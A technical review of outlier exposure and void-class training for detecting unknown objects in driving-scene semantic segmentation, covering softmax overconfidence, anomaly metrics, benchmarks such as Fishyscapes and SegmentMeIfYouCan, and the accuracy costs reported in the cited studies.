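# Outlier exposure and void-class training for detecting unknown objects in driving perception, and their cost in accuracy

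## How segmentation networks label road scenes, and what they do with unknown objects

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label to every pixel of an image. In automated driving, the labels show which pixels of a camera image are road, sidewalk, a person or a car. A neural network does this after training on images that people have outlined and labelled by hand. The developers choose the list of classes before training begins. If a mattress falls off a truck and "mattress" is not on the list, the network still assigns each of the mattress's pixels to one of the listed classes. Researchers have tried to address this by training networks on stand-ins for unknown objects, which can reduce accuracy on the ordinary classes.

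Most of this research takes its list of classes from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from some 50 cities, mainly in Germany. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes 5,000 finely annotated images, each of which took more than an hour and a half to label and check. The annotators used 30 classes. The benchmark drops the rare ones, and the remaining 19 are the known classes. Eight of them cover people and vehicles (person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train). The other eleven cover the surroundings: sky, terrain, vegetation, buildings, fences, walls, poles, traffic signs, traffic lights, sidewalk and road. The annotators labeled unclear regions as void, and training and scoring normally skip void pixels.

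### From pixels to labels

An image enters the network as a grid of colour values. The first half of a typical network shrinks the grid while computing more abstract features at each location, and the second half enlarges it again. At the end every pixel has 19 numbers, one per known class. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all 19 results,

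$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{19} e^{f_r}},$$

where $f_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The pixel gets the label with the highest probability.

The 19 probabilities add up to one for any image, and there is no twentieth output for unknown objects, so an unknown object must get a known label. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which might have helped to identify such objects. Suppose, with three classes for simplicity, that a pixel has logits of 10 for road, 4 for sidewalk and 3 for person. Softmax gives road a probability of 99.7%. If each logit drops by 9, to 1, −5 and −6, every class has much weaker support, but road still gets 99.7% because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

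The winning label often also has high confidence, which depends on the logits. Training rewards the network for pushing the probability of the correct class towards one, and every training pixel belongs to a known class, so the network is never trained to spread probability evenly across the classes. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU network's confidence approaches one along almost every straight line outwards from the origin of the input space. ReLU units pass positive values and set negative ones to zero, so a network built from them divides the input space into a finite number of regions and behaves as a linear function within each. A line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on each logit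 changes at a constant rate, and the fastest-growing one pulls away from the rest, so its softmax probability approaches one. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to temper overconfident networks, does not prevent this.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to photographs, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded. The theorem still shows that nothing in the architecture lowers confidence as inputs become stranger. They contrast this architecture with radial basis function networks, an older design that measures distance to stored examples and gives every class nearly the same probability far from the data, even with a softmax on top.

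*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a strong segmentation network confidently labelling a tiger in a street scene as "person". Another version of the paper, *Fishyscapes*, describes a dog that the network labels as "road", also with high confidence. The second mistake is worse because a vehicle would still have reason to brake for a "person", whereas "road" means free space. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which small objects on the street vanish from the label map altogether. The basic design has not changed since, and *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) still describes segmentation as a task that forces a classification at every pixel, with errors passing on to planning and control.

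Because the predicted label can't mark an object as unknown, researchers add a second output, an anomaly score, which gives each pixel a number that should be high on unknown objects and low elsewhere. The simplest scores are computed from the softmax probabilities and require no further training. One is one minus the maximum softmax probability, which is high when the network's confidence is low. Another is the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all 19 classes have equal probability.

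Both assume that the network is uncertain where the object is unknown. Lis and colleagues found that in driving scenes the uncertain regions tend to be elsewhere. They also tried more elaborate uncertainty estimates, such as the disagreement among four copies of a network trained from different random starts, but still got many false alarms in irrelevant parts of the image. One reason, according to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025), is that entropy is also high where an ordinary pixel is ambiguous, so entropy alone does not distinguish ambiguous pixels from unknown objects.

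### Measuring accuracy and detection

The standard measure of accuracy on the known classes is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for one class is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If the annotators marked 1,000 pixels as person, and the network labels 900 of those and 100 others as person, the score is 900 divided by 1,100, or 82%. Cordts and colleagues count pixels over the whole test set, then average the scores of the 19 classes. They exclude void pixels, so a network could label every fallen mattress as road without lowering its mIoU, provided the annotators had marked the mattresses void. Large objects also count for more in mIoU, so Cordts and colleagues report a second version that gives more weight to people and vehicles that appear small in the image.

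Anomaly scores need other measures because someone has to pick a threshold and flag every pixel that scores above it. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects. Recall is the share of unknown-object pixels that are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more of them but usually flags more known pixels too. Average precision (AP, also written AUPRC) is the precision averaged over all levels of recall as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. A perfect score has an AP of 100%, and a random score has an AP equal to the share of unknown pixels in the data. The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of known pixels flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unknown pixels, so lower values are better.

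A small FPR95 can still mean a lot of false alarms. A typical image in these datasets measures 2048 × 1024 pixels, or about 2.1 million in total. If a box on the road covers 900 of them (30 × 30), the detector catches 95% of the box, or 855 pixels, at the FPR95 threshold. With an FPR95 of 1%, it also flags about 21,000 pixels of road, wall and sky, so precision, the share of flagged pixels that belong to the box, is only about 4%. The false positive rate would have to drop to 0.04% for precision to reach 50%. Looking only at the road helps somewhat. If the road fills 39% of the image, the same 1% rate produces about 8,200 false pixels, and precision rises to roughly 9%.

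The harm done by 21,000 false pixels depends on where they are. Specks scattered along the edges of buildings are easy to filter out, but a single block 145 pixels on a side looks like an obstacle. FPR95 is the same in both cases. Pixel counts can also hide missed objects. If a test set contains an animal of 100,000 pixels and the 900-pixel box, a detector can catch 95% of all unknown pixels while missing the box entirely.

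Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) therefore report object-level scores alongside pixel scores in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. They treat each connected patch of unknown pixels as one object. For each true object, they divide its overlap with the predicted patches that touch it by the union of the object and those patches, excluding any pixels that correctly cover a neighbouring object. The object counts as found if the result exceeds a threshold. A predicted patch counts as a false alarm if too little of it lies on true objects. The summary score, F1, is twice the number of objects found, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms. They average F1 over thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75.

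A detector can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other. In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, one detector ranked pixels slightly better than another on the same road-obstacle images (AP of 94.4% against 92.0%) but was far worse at producing clean objects (F1 of 43.3% against 78.4%).

Object scores require a definite threshold. By default, the benchmark uses the one that gives the best pixel-level F1 against the test labels. Shoeb and colleagues argue that developers seldom have many labelled unknown objects for setting a threshold before deployment. They add that some detectors work only within a narrow range of thresholds, a weakness that neither AP nor the benchmark's F1 shows. They also object to the rule that discards predicted patches of fewer than 50 pixels on the road-obstacle images, which removes noise but also the small debris that pixel-level methods should be good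 at finding.

### The test sets

*Lost and Found* is the oldest camera test set in common use. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) recorded real objects, such as a wooden pallet and a soccer ball, on real streets and annotated 2,104 frames from 112 video sequences. They were concerned with lost cargo and debris, which caused 25,000 crashes a year in the United States according to a 2004 figure they cite. The original labels cover only the obstacles and the road, and they include children and bicycles as hazards although both belong to known classes. Chan and colleagues use a filtered version that leaves out the children and bicycles.

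Fishyscapes, the benchmark by Blum and colleagues, has three parts. Fishyscapes Lost and Found adds labels for the rest of the scene to a selection of the real Lost and Found photographs, so that false alarms on buildings count too. Fishyscapes Static pastes cut-out animals, chairs, bottles and similar objects from Pascal VOC, a general photo collection, into Cityscapes images. Fishyscapes Web does the same with objects from new internet pictures, and Blum and colleagues planned a new edition every three months so that no one could tune a method to a fixed set of objects.

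RoadAnomaly, from Lis and colleagues, consists of 60 web photographs of real animals, rocks, lost tyres and construction equipment on or near roads. SegmentMeIfYouCan extends it with two tracks. The anomaly track has 100 web photographs with real unknown objects anywhere in the scene. The obstacle track has 327 photographs of real objects on the road ahead, some at night or in snow, and its evaluation covers only the road area. Each of these sets covers a few dozen kinds of object at most. They remain in use. Delić and colleagues evaluate on both tracks and on OoDIS, a newer set of labels that marks each unknown object separately in SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes Lost and Found.

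Pasted objects are easy to produce in large numbers, but a detector may respond to the traces of pasting. The 2019 Web editions offer some evidence of this. Between March and June, Blum and colleagues improved the blending of the objects into the street images, adding motion blur, glow and other effects. The AP of one detector, which scores how unusual the network's internal features are, fell from 78.9% to 41.9%. The objects were also new, so blending may not account for the whole drop, though the AP of softmax entropy barely changed, from 23.6% to 23.8%. Shoeb and colleagues leave Fishyscapes Static out of their survey because its images resemble the training images that many methods create by pasting outliers into road scenes.

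The table below compares the test sets. The third column gives the share of scored pixels that belong to unknown objects, which is also the AP of a random score. The last column gives the AP of a plain softmax score, which is the entropy for Fishyscapes and RoadAnomaly and the maximum probability for the other test sets. These AP figures come from Blum and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

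| Test set | Unknown objects | Unknown share of scored pixels | AP of softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, filtered | real | 0.8% | 30.1% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | real | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Fishyscapes Static | pasted | 2.5% | 15.4% |
| Fishyscapes Web (March and June 2019) | pasted | 2.6–2.8% | 23.6–23.8% |
| RoadAnomaly | real | – | 15.7% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | real | 14% | 28.0% |
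| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | real | 0.3% | 15.7% |

An AP means little without the third column. Animals and odd vehicles fill much of the image in the anomaly track, so a random score would already earn half of the 28.0% there. The 15.7% on the obstacle track is about fifty times chance. AP also depends on which part of the image is evaluated. The first two rows use the same recordings, but the softmax score does far better in the first, where false alarms on houses or trees are not counted.

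### The softmax baseline and two ways to train beyond it

The starting point is a 2019 test on the Fishyscapes benchmark, in which Blum and colleagues used the softmax entropy of DeepLabv3+ as the anomaly score, without any extra training. DeepLabv3+ was then a leading segmentation network, with an mIoU of 80.3% on Cityscapes. Its AP was 2.9% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found and 15.4% on Static, and its FPR95 was 44.8% and 39.8% respectively. On an image of 2.1 million pixels, an FPR95 of 44.8% means flagging about 940,000 known pixels to catch 95% of the unknown ones, which is useless to a vehicle. Blum and colleagues attributed the gap between the real objects in Lost and Found and the pasted ones in Static to the small size of the real objects and to the Lost and Found streets, industrial areas and car parks, which look unlike Cityscapes.

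The maximum softmax probability also performs poorly at the object level. On the anomaly track, Chan and colleagues found that it missed 204 of 262 objects at the most lenient overlap threshold and produced 681 false patches.

Part of the weakness came from the networks of the time. Shoeb and colleagues repeated the test with a newer network, built on the pretrained image model DINOv2 and reaching 83% mIoU. Softmax entropy scored an AP of 42.7% on the obstacle track and 36.9% on the filtered Lost and Found. The largest raw logit, which keeps the overall level that softmax discards, did no better on the obstacle track but reached 60.2% on Lost and Found. Specialised methods score much higher. He and colleagues' method, which combines outlier training with a vision-language model, has an AP of 79.2% on RoadAnomaly, 95.1% on the anomaly track and 91.0% on the obstacle track. Stronger networks,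 outlier data and language features all contribute to such scores, so the gain over the 2019 baseline is not due to outlier training alone.

The two training ideas start from the same observation, that an ordinary segmentation network never sees an example of "none of these". Void-class training gives it a twentieth output and teaches that output to fire on pixels outside the known classes, for instance the void pixels that normal training skips. The probability of the void class then serves as the anomaly score. Outlier exposure, in its basic form, keeps the 19 outputs and changes the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

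$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on known pixels} + \lambda \times \text{loss on outliers}.$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The second might penalise any confident prediction on an outlier pixel, which raises the entropy there, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much this penalty counts relative to ordinary accuracy. Hein and colleagues used a loss of this form for image classification, with random noise as the outliers. For road scenes, the outliers are usually photographs of objects from other datasets.

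These approaches can be combined. Void pixels can supply the outliers for an entropy loss, and pasted objects can train a void class. With any of these combinations, training can make the network label roads and pedestrians less accurately if it changes the weights used for those classes. In the 2019 Fishyscapes comparison, adding a void class raised the AP to 10.3% on Lost and Found and 45.0% on Static, while mIoU fell from 80.3% to 70.4%.

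## Training an extra void class on unlabelled pixels

Cityscapes already contains pixels that its annotators marked as void because they fitted none of its classes. According to the label definitions, void covers patches of ground that match no class, things that may be gone the next day (bins, prams, bags, wheelchairs, animals) and background clutter too indistinct to name. It also covers mountains, street lights, the backs of traffic signs and the bonnet of the recording car. In the usual 19-class setup, developers add to void the classes that the benchmark drops as rare, such as parking areas, guard rails, tunnels, caravans and trailers.

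Developers normally ignore all these pixels because none of the 19 outputs would be right. They set the loss there to zero, so training doesn't correct the network's predictions there. But void pixels are attractive as outlier examples because annotators have already outlined them. They also come from the same camera and streets as the known classes, so a network can't pick them out by image quality or traces of pasting.

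### From 19 outputs to 20

The change to the network is small. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features at a pixel, and a twentieth set of weights gives a twentieth logit, $f_{20}$. Softmax then runs over 20 logits instead of 19. Void pixels get the label 20 and enter the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label $y$:

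$$\text{loss} = -\log p_y.$$

Each training step raises the logit of the correct label in proportion to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives that label, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. Suppose the network gives a pixel on the side of a bin 95% for road and 1% for void. The correct label is void, so the step raises the void logit with a strength of 0.99 and lowers the road logit with a strength of 0.95. On a real road pixel with the same 1% for void, the step lowers the void logit with a strength of 0.01. These small corrections add up because known pixels make up most of every image, so training keeps the void output low on ordinary streets.

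The void probability $p_{20}$, which serves as the anomaly score, can use the overall level of the known-class logits, which a softmax over the known classes alone discards. In the earlier three-class example, logits of 10, 4 and 3 and logits of 1, −5 and −6 both gave road 99.7%. With a void logit of 2 added to each set, the void probability is 0.03% for the first and 73% for the second, because the softmax now compares the known logits with the void logit. The void score can also stay low on a kerb that might be either road or sidewalk, where entropy is high. Both advantages depend on how the void logit behaves on objects that were not in the training images, which the loss does not directly control.

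The void score can flag a pixel even when another class scores higher. If a pixel gets 60% for road and 30% for void, its label is road, but a 20% threshold on the void score still flags it. Developers can therefore choose the label from the 19 known classes alone and use the twentieth output only as a score. This choice affects measured accuracy.

### The Fishyscapes experiment

Blum and colleagues trained networks on void pixels as a substitute for unknown objects, partly to keep their benchmark fair. Training on Pascal VOC, the source of the objects in Fishyscapes Static, would have shown the networks the kinds of object in the test. They argued that if the outliers are known, a benchmark can't show whether a network separates streets from everything else or only from those outliers.

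Three networks were trained on the void pixels in different ways. The first had the extra void class. The second kept its 19 outputs and was trained to maximize softmax entropy on void pixels. The third was a Dirichlet network, which predicts both the class probabilities and how certain they are.

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of probabilities, with one positive number $\alpha_k$ per class. The network sets $\alpha_k = e^{f_k}$, so the average probability of class $k$, which is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of all the alphas, equals the softmax. The size of the alphas also determines how concentrated the distribution is around that average. With three classes, values of 50, 50 and 1 describe a pixel for which the first two classes are almost certainly about equally likely, such as a pixel on the kerb. Values of 1, 1 and 1 make every list of probabilities equally likely.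 Training pulled known pixels towards alphas that sum to 100, nearly all of it on the correct class, and void pixels towards alphas of 1. The anomaly score was the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which is high when the distribution is flat.

The table compares these results with those of the public DeepLabv3+ network and a Bayesian version of DeepLab. The Bayesian version was trained without void pixels. It processes an image several times, switching off random units each time, and scores how much the predictions disagree. The second mIoU column comes from an appendix where Blum and colleagues tested segmentation on a harder mixture of foggy scenes, unusual driving scenes from WildDash and 50 images from Mapillary Vistas, a street dataset recorded around the world. All figures are percentages.

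| Network and score | mIoU, Cityscapes | mIoU, harder images | Lost and Found, AP / FPR95 | Static, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public baseline, softmax entropy | 80.3 | 45.5 | 2.9 / 44.8 | 15.4 / 39.8 |
| Void class | 70.4 | – | 10.3 / 22.1 | 45.0 / 19.4 |
| Maximum entropy on void pixels | 79.0 | 35.8 | 1.7 / 30.6 | 27.5 / 23.6 |
| Dirichlet network, void pixels | 70.5 | 37.5 | 34.3 / 47.4 | 31.3 / 84.6 |
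| Bayesian network, no void pixels | 73.8 | 30.3 | 9.8 / 38.5 | 48.7 / 15.5 |

The void class outperformed maximum entropy on both test sets, and Blum and colleagues found the same on the two Web editions. It roughly halved the baseline's FPR95, but a rate of 22.1% still means that about 460,000 known pixels in a typical image are wrongly flagged as unknown. Its AP was more than four times as high on Static as on Lost and Found, where unknown pixels are much rarer, but its FPR95 was similar on both.

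Training on void pixels wasn't necessary to detect unknown objects this well. The Bayesian network came within half a point of the void class in AP on Lost and Found and did better on Static. On Lost and Found, the void class also raised false alarms where the streets looked unlike Cityscapes, often where the ordinary class predictions were wrong too. It was evidently responding to domain shift as well as to unknown objects.

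The Dirichlet network is harder to judge because its results were mixed. Its AP of 34.3% on Lost and Found was by far the highest in the comparison, and in example images it distinguished unknown objects from merely unfamiliar surroundings. But its FPR95 on Static was 84.6%, compared with 95% for flagging pixels at random, because it ranked some unknown pixels very high and others below most of the street. Blum and colleagues also report that training with special losses such as this one was often unstable or did not converge. To get a usable classifier, they had to scale down the two Dirichlet terms to a tenth and initialize all but the last layer with the public network's weights.

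### The ten-point loss

Blum and colleagues attribute the lower mIoU to special training losses. That explanation fits the void class poorly, since its loss is ordinary cross-entropy with one more class. Training on void pixels can't be the whole cause either, because the maximum-entropy network learned from the same pixels and lost only 1.3 points on Cityscapes.

The comparison with the baseline isn't like for like. The 80.3% belongs to a public model with an Xception-71 backbone (the part of the network that computes the features), which Blum and colleagues used unchanged. They don't report the backbone, number of training steps or starting weights for the void-class and maximum-entropy networks. They trained the Bayesian network for 90,000 steps on a smaller backbone, Xception-65, starting from weights trained for general image classification. It reached 73.8%, a loss of 6.5 points, though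 it was trained without void pixels. Some of that loss may come from the randomly disabled units. Still, if the void-class network had a similar backbone and schedule, a good part of its ten-point loss could have come from retraining alone.

Scoring may account for another part of the lost accuracy. If the mIoU calculation allows void predictions, it counts a void label on a pedestrian as an error but gives no credit for labelling a bin void, because the annotators also marked the bin void and the calculation skips those pixels. The net effect on the score depends on which pixels the network labels void. In the earlier example, the network finds 900 of 1,000 person pixels and wrongly labels 100 others as person, for a score of 82%. If it labels 50 of the 900 correct pixels void, the score drops to 77%. If it instead labels 50 of the 100 false ones void, the score rises to 86%, because fewer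 pixels are wrongly labelled person.

Blum and colleagues do not say whether void could be a pixel's predicted label when they computed the 70.4%. A remark in their appendix suggests that it could. They left the void class out of a separate test on detecting wrong labels because a high void output "produces the exact misclassification it is detecting", which only makes sense if void can be the predicted label.

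Such competition could more easily account for the whole drop in mIoU, from 80.3% to 70.4%, if it mainly affected a few small classes, since mIoU gives every class equal weight. A loss of 38 points in each of five classes lowers the average over all 19 by ten points. Traffic signs, poles, fences, walls and trucks are plausible candidates, because void contains the backs of signs, street lights, guard rails and trailers. If the void output instead took correct pixels evenly from all classes, it would have to capture about 12% of them, and a network trained on Cityscapes seems unlikely to label an eighth of its roads and buildings void. Blum and colleagues report no scores by class, so this explanation remains a guess.

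A fair test would retrain the 19-output network with void pixels ignored, using the same backbone and schedule as the void-class network. It would then score the void-class network twice, once with void as a possible prediction and once with predictions restricted to the known classes. Until someone runs that comparison, the ten-point drop is better read as the result of one particular retraining than as the general effect of adding a void class.

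The maximum-entropy network lost little accuracy on Cityscapes, where its mIoU was 79.0%, but much more on the harder images, where its mIoU was 35.8%, almost ten points below the baseline. The Dirichlet network, which had done far worse on Cityscapes, kept slightly more accuracy on the harder images. The Bayesian network lost the most, so void pixels are again not the obvious cause.

### Good on Cityscapes, worse on Lost and Found

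Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, repeated the maximum-entropy idea with a stronger network. They started from a DeepLabv3+ model with an mIoU of 90% on the Cityscapes validation images and trained it for 8 more epochs (passes over the training data), with a weight of 0.05 on the void-pixel loss and 0.95 on the ordinary loss. They describe the effect on segmentation as marginal, based on comparing label maps, and give no mIoU for this run. This is weaker evidence than a score, but a fall of ten points would probably have been visible.

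On Cityscapes validation images, the retrained network was better at picking out unlabelled things, which it had not seen in training. On Lost and Found it was much worse than before, with AP falling by 29 points to 17%. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random unknown pixel scores higher than a random known one, fell by 5 points to 88%. Entropy rose inside the lost objects, as intended, but also on many ordinary pixels, which vastly outnumber the pixels in those objects.

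Chan and colleagues concluded that this training suits only the detection of Cityscapes' own unlabelled things, and they switched to photographs from a general image collection as their outliers. In the Fishyscapes experiment, maximum entropy on void pixels also lowered AP on Lost and Found, from 2.9% to 1.7%, although the test used different labels and a different network. Training an extra void class raised AP. One possible reason is that the extra output lets the network mark void pixels separately, whereas the entropy loss adds to a signal that is already high on ambiguous but harmless pixels. Neither group tested this explanation, and Chan and colleagues never trained an extra void class.

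### A narrow and untidy class

Void pixels are a narrow sample of unknown objects. They all come from the same 2,975 training images of mostly German cities in daylight. The bonnet of the recording car looks much the same in every image, so a network can lower its loss by recognising it without learning anything about obstacles. Void objects such as bins and street lights mostly stand at the side of the road, not in the lane where a lost tyre would lie. Void also includes animals, but training on a few small dogs on sidewalks does little to teach a network to react to a cow in front of the car.

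The void class also covers very different things. Cars share features with one another, but a pram, a mountain and the back of a sign have little in common except that none of them belongs to a known class. The void logit is a weighted sum of features, so it is high only where the features point in a direction that training has associated with void. To map such different things to one direction, the earlier layers may have to change features that the known classes also use, which is one way a void class could reduce accuracy. The model will still label a new object as road if its features are closer to those of road than to those of void objects such as bins and prams.

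Many void pixels closely resemble pixels of known classes. The back of a traffic sign is void while its front is a known class, and a street light is void although its post looks like a pole. A network trained to label such similar pixels differently learns the conventions of the Cityscapes annotators, which can cause errors on other datasets. For example, the 19-class setup discards Cityscapes' separate parking class, so a network trained on the discarded pixels learns that car-park surfaces are void. In the car parks of Lost and Found, it may flag the ground around the obstacle. Blum and colleagues exclude void background pixels from scoring on Static because they "may be borderline" cases, so the benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms on the things a network with a void class is trained to flag.

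Williams, Gadd and colleagues (2021), in *Fool Me Once*, used void pixels in a way that avoids forcing them into one tidy class. They trained on Cityscapes and Berkeley DeepDrive, an American driving dataset with its own void label, and treated the void pixels of both as outliers. They added crops from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Instead of a twentieth output, the network has a separate branch that scores each pixel as known or unknown, and a contrastive loss shapes the features that this branch receives. For two known pixels with feature vectors $z_a$ and $z_b$, the loss is

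$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_a \cdot z_b / \tau)}{\sum_{c \neq a} \exp(z_a \cdot z_c / \tau)},$$

where the sum runs over the other known vectors and the outlier vectors in the batch, and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss falls when known pixels become more alike and when outliers become less like them. It never asks outliers to resemble each other, because Williams and colleagues expected anything so diverse to have dissimilar features. They also drop the 20% of outlier vectors most similar to known ones. They introduced that filter for ImageNet crops that happen to show cars or people, but it would suit the back of a traffic sign just as well.

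Williams and colleagues tested their method on driving images with objects pasted in. The overlap between the flagged area and the true object was 51%, compared with 41% for a plain known-or-unknown loss on the same training images and 16% for the softmax baseline. They did not train on void pixels alone, so it is unknown how much those pixels contributed to the gain.

Their second test treats a wrong "unknown" differently from the Fishyscapes mIoU. They took the 1,000 WildDash images that the baseline segmented worst, excluded the pixels each network rated most unfamiliar, and computed mIoU on the rest. With 40% of pixels excluded, their network scored about 20 points higher than the alternatives, many of which did no better than the baseline despite training on outliers. In one scene, a pedestrian stands closer to the camera than any in the training images. The baseline labels the pedestrian's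 shirt as sky with high confidence. The new network also gets the labels wrong, but it flags the pedestrian as unknown, so the vehicle can disregard those labels. A standard mIoU that allows void as a predicted class would count that flag as an error on the person class.

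## Where the training outliers come from and how they are put into road images

General photo collections offer a far wider choice of unknown objects than the void pixels of one street dataset. ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, has outlines around objects from 80 categories. But a photograph of a banjo in a living room differs from a street scene in its camera, lighting and background as well as in the banjo, and a network can lower its loss by learning any of these differences. Which one it learns depends a good deal on how the object is inserted into the training image.

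### Whole photographs

The simplest method is to add the photographs unchanged. Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, trained a separate network with two outputs, known and unknown. They labelled every pixel of the road images known. ImageNet has no pixel-level labels, so they labelled every pixel of its photographs unknown.

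This gives the same kinds of object conflicting labels, known in some images and unknown in others, because ImageNet also contains known objects. Some of its categories are types of car, and people appear in photographs of other things, such as banjos.

Bevandić and colleagues repeated the road images so that training used as many pixels from road images as from ImageNet. About ten of the 1,000 ImageNet categories are car-like, so a car appears in roughly one ImageNet photograph in 100 but in almost every road image. When similar pixels carry different labels, cross-entropy training moves the predicted probability of each label towards its share of those pixels. About 1% of car pixels would be labelled unknown if cars took up the same area in both collections. The share is probably higher, since a car in ImageNet is often the subject of the photograph, but the network should still predict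 "known" for cars. The margin is smaller for objects that are rarer in road images. The networks gave raised unknown scores to parts of some ordinary road images, and Bevandić and colleagues suspected that ImageNet categories such as caravan, sports car and dome were the cause.

Chan and colleagues instead filtered the photographs, dropping every COCO image that contains an object from a Cityscapes class, such as a person, car or traffic light, and every image less than 480 pixels high or wide. That left 46,751 images. In each epoch they mixed a random 297 of these into the 2,975 Cityscapes images, so the network saw at most 1,188 COCO images over four epochs. The filter relies on COCO's object categories, which don't include sky, trees, buildings or grass. The grass behind a giraffe can therefore still conflict with the terrain class unless training ignores those pixels. Williams and colleagues'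 similarity filter needs no class labels, so it could catch some of these cases.

Even when no labels conflict, a network can learn to tell two photo collections apart without recognising any objects. When Bevandić and colleagues used Cityscapes as the road data, their network flagged 94% of the pixels in Mapillary Vistas as unknown, although Vistas also shows streets. All Cityscapes images come from the same camera setup, and the network had apparently learned to treat other cameras as unknown. When they used the more varied Vistas as the road data, the network flagged only 0.01% of Cityscapes pixels, but 99.99% of pixels in Pascal VOC photographs that contain no known objects.

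That result looks close to perfect, but the network failed when an image contained both known and unknown pixels. Bevandić and colleagues pasted Pascal animals into Vistas street scenes, and the AP was 13.1% for animals covering at least a tenth of the image and 2.4% for a set with smaller ones. None of the training images had contained a border between known and unknown pixels.

### Cutting and pasting

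Tian, Liu and colleagues had two objections to whole COCO photographs, which they set out in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021). Such images contain almost nothing but outlier pixels, which makes training on them unstable. They also lack the street context that the network needs to keep labelling known classes well. Tian and colleagues' alternative, AnomalyMix, builds a mixed image in four steps:

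1. Choose a COCO photograph without any object type found in Cityscapes or the test sets, and cut out an object along its labelled outline.
2. Resize the object or transform it in some other way.
3. Place it somewhere in a Cityscapes image.
4. Relabel the pixels it covers as unknown, and leave all other labels alone.

If $x$ is the street image, $o$ is the object on a blank canvas of the same size, and $s$ is a mask that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the new image is

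$$x' = (1 - s)\,x + s\,o.$$

Cutting an object out along its outline also removes the label conflict in the background, because its original surroundings are not pasted into the road image. The results rarely look natural, though. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) choose both size and position at random, so a refrigerator can appear in the sky with the lighting of the kitchen where it was photographed.

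It is hard to tell how much pasting contributes. On Lost and Found, Tian and colleagues report an AP of 50.7% for softmax entropy without outlier training and 71.2% for Chan and colleagues' training on whole photographs. Tian and colleagues' full method reached 78.3%, but it also changed the loss. When they combined AnomalyMix with an extra class and a plain entropy loss, the AP was 69.0%. That run fine-tuned only the last block of the network, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pasting either, but it gives no sign that pasting alone beats training on whole photographs.

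Whole photographs clearly worked better for Chan and colleagues than for Bevandić and colleagues. One possible reason is that Chan and colleagues kept the 19 class outputs and showed the network ten street images for every outlier photograph. The two-output network of Bevandić and colleagues only had to learn to tell the two image collections apart.

Pasting made a large difference for that network. Bevandić and colleagues took ImageNet objects with the rectangular bounding boxes around them, shrank each box to 5% of a Vistas image and pasted it at a random position. They mixed these images with whole ImageNet photographs in which only the area inside the box counted as unknown. The AP rose from 13.1% to 87.9% on the large pasted animals and from 2.4% to 78.6% on the set with smaller ones. However, the AP for separating WildDash street scenes from entirely unrelated images fell from 89.2%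 to 68.6%.

AP rose only from 2.4% to 25.6% on street images with real animals, and there were just eight of these. The comparison also favours the new network, because Bevandić and colleagues had removed street images with animals from its training data, while the earlier network had learned from Vistas images in which animals counted as known.

### Learning the paste instead of the object

The much higher scores on pasted animals than on real ones may be due to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in training. With pasted objects, the cue could be a hard edge, a mismatch in lighting or blur, or the look of images from another camera.

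Bevandić and colleagues checked for this by pasting in known objects, which a good detector should mostly ignore. The table gives the AP, in percent, for detecting these objects with the network trained on whole photographs and the one trained with pasted boxes. Both networks used Vistas as the road data.

| Pasted known object | Whole photographs | Pasted boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Moved within the same Vistas image | 3.6 | 19.7 |
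| From one Cityscapes image to another | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| From Vistas into Cityscapes | 9.1 | 34.1 |

Training with pasted boxes raised the AP in all three tests. The camera and weather are the same throughout a single image, so the network must have reacted to the boxes' edges or odd position. Bevandić and colleagues concluded that the network's success with pasted animals came partly from recognising the pasting. This probably didn't account for most of the success, since the AP was far higher for animals than for boxes, though the test sets differ in how many pixels the pasted objects cover.

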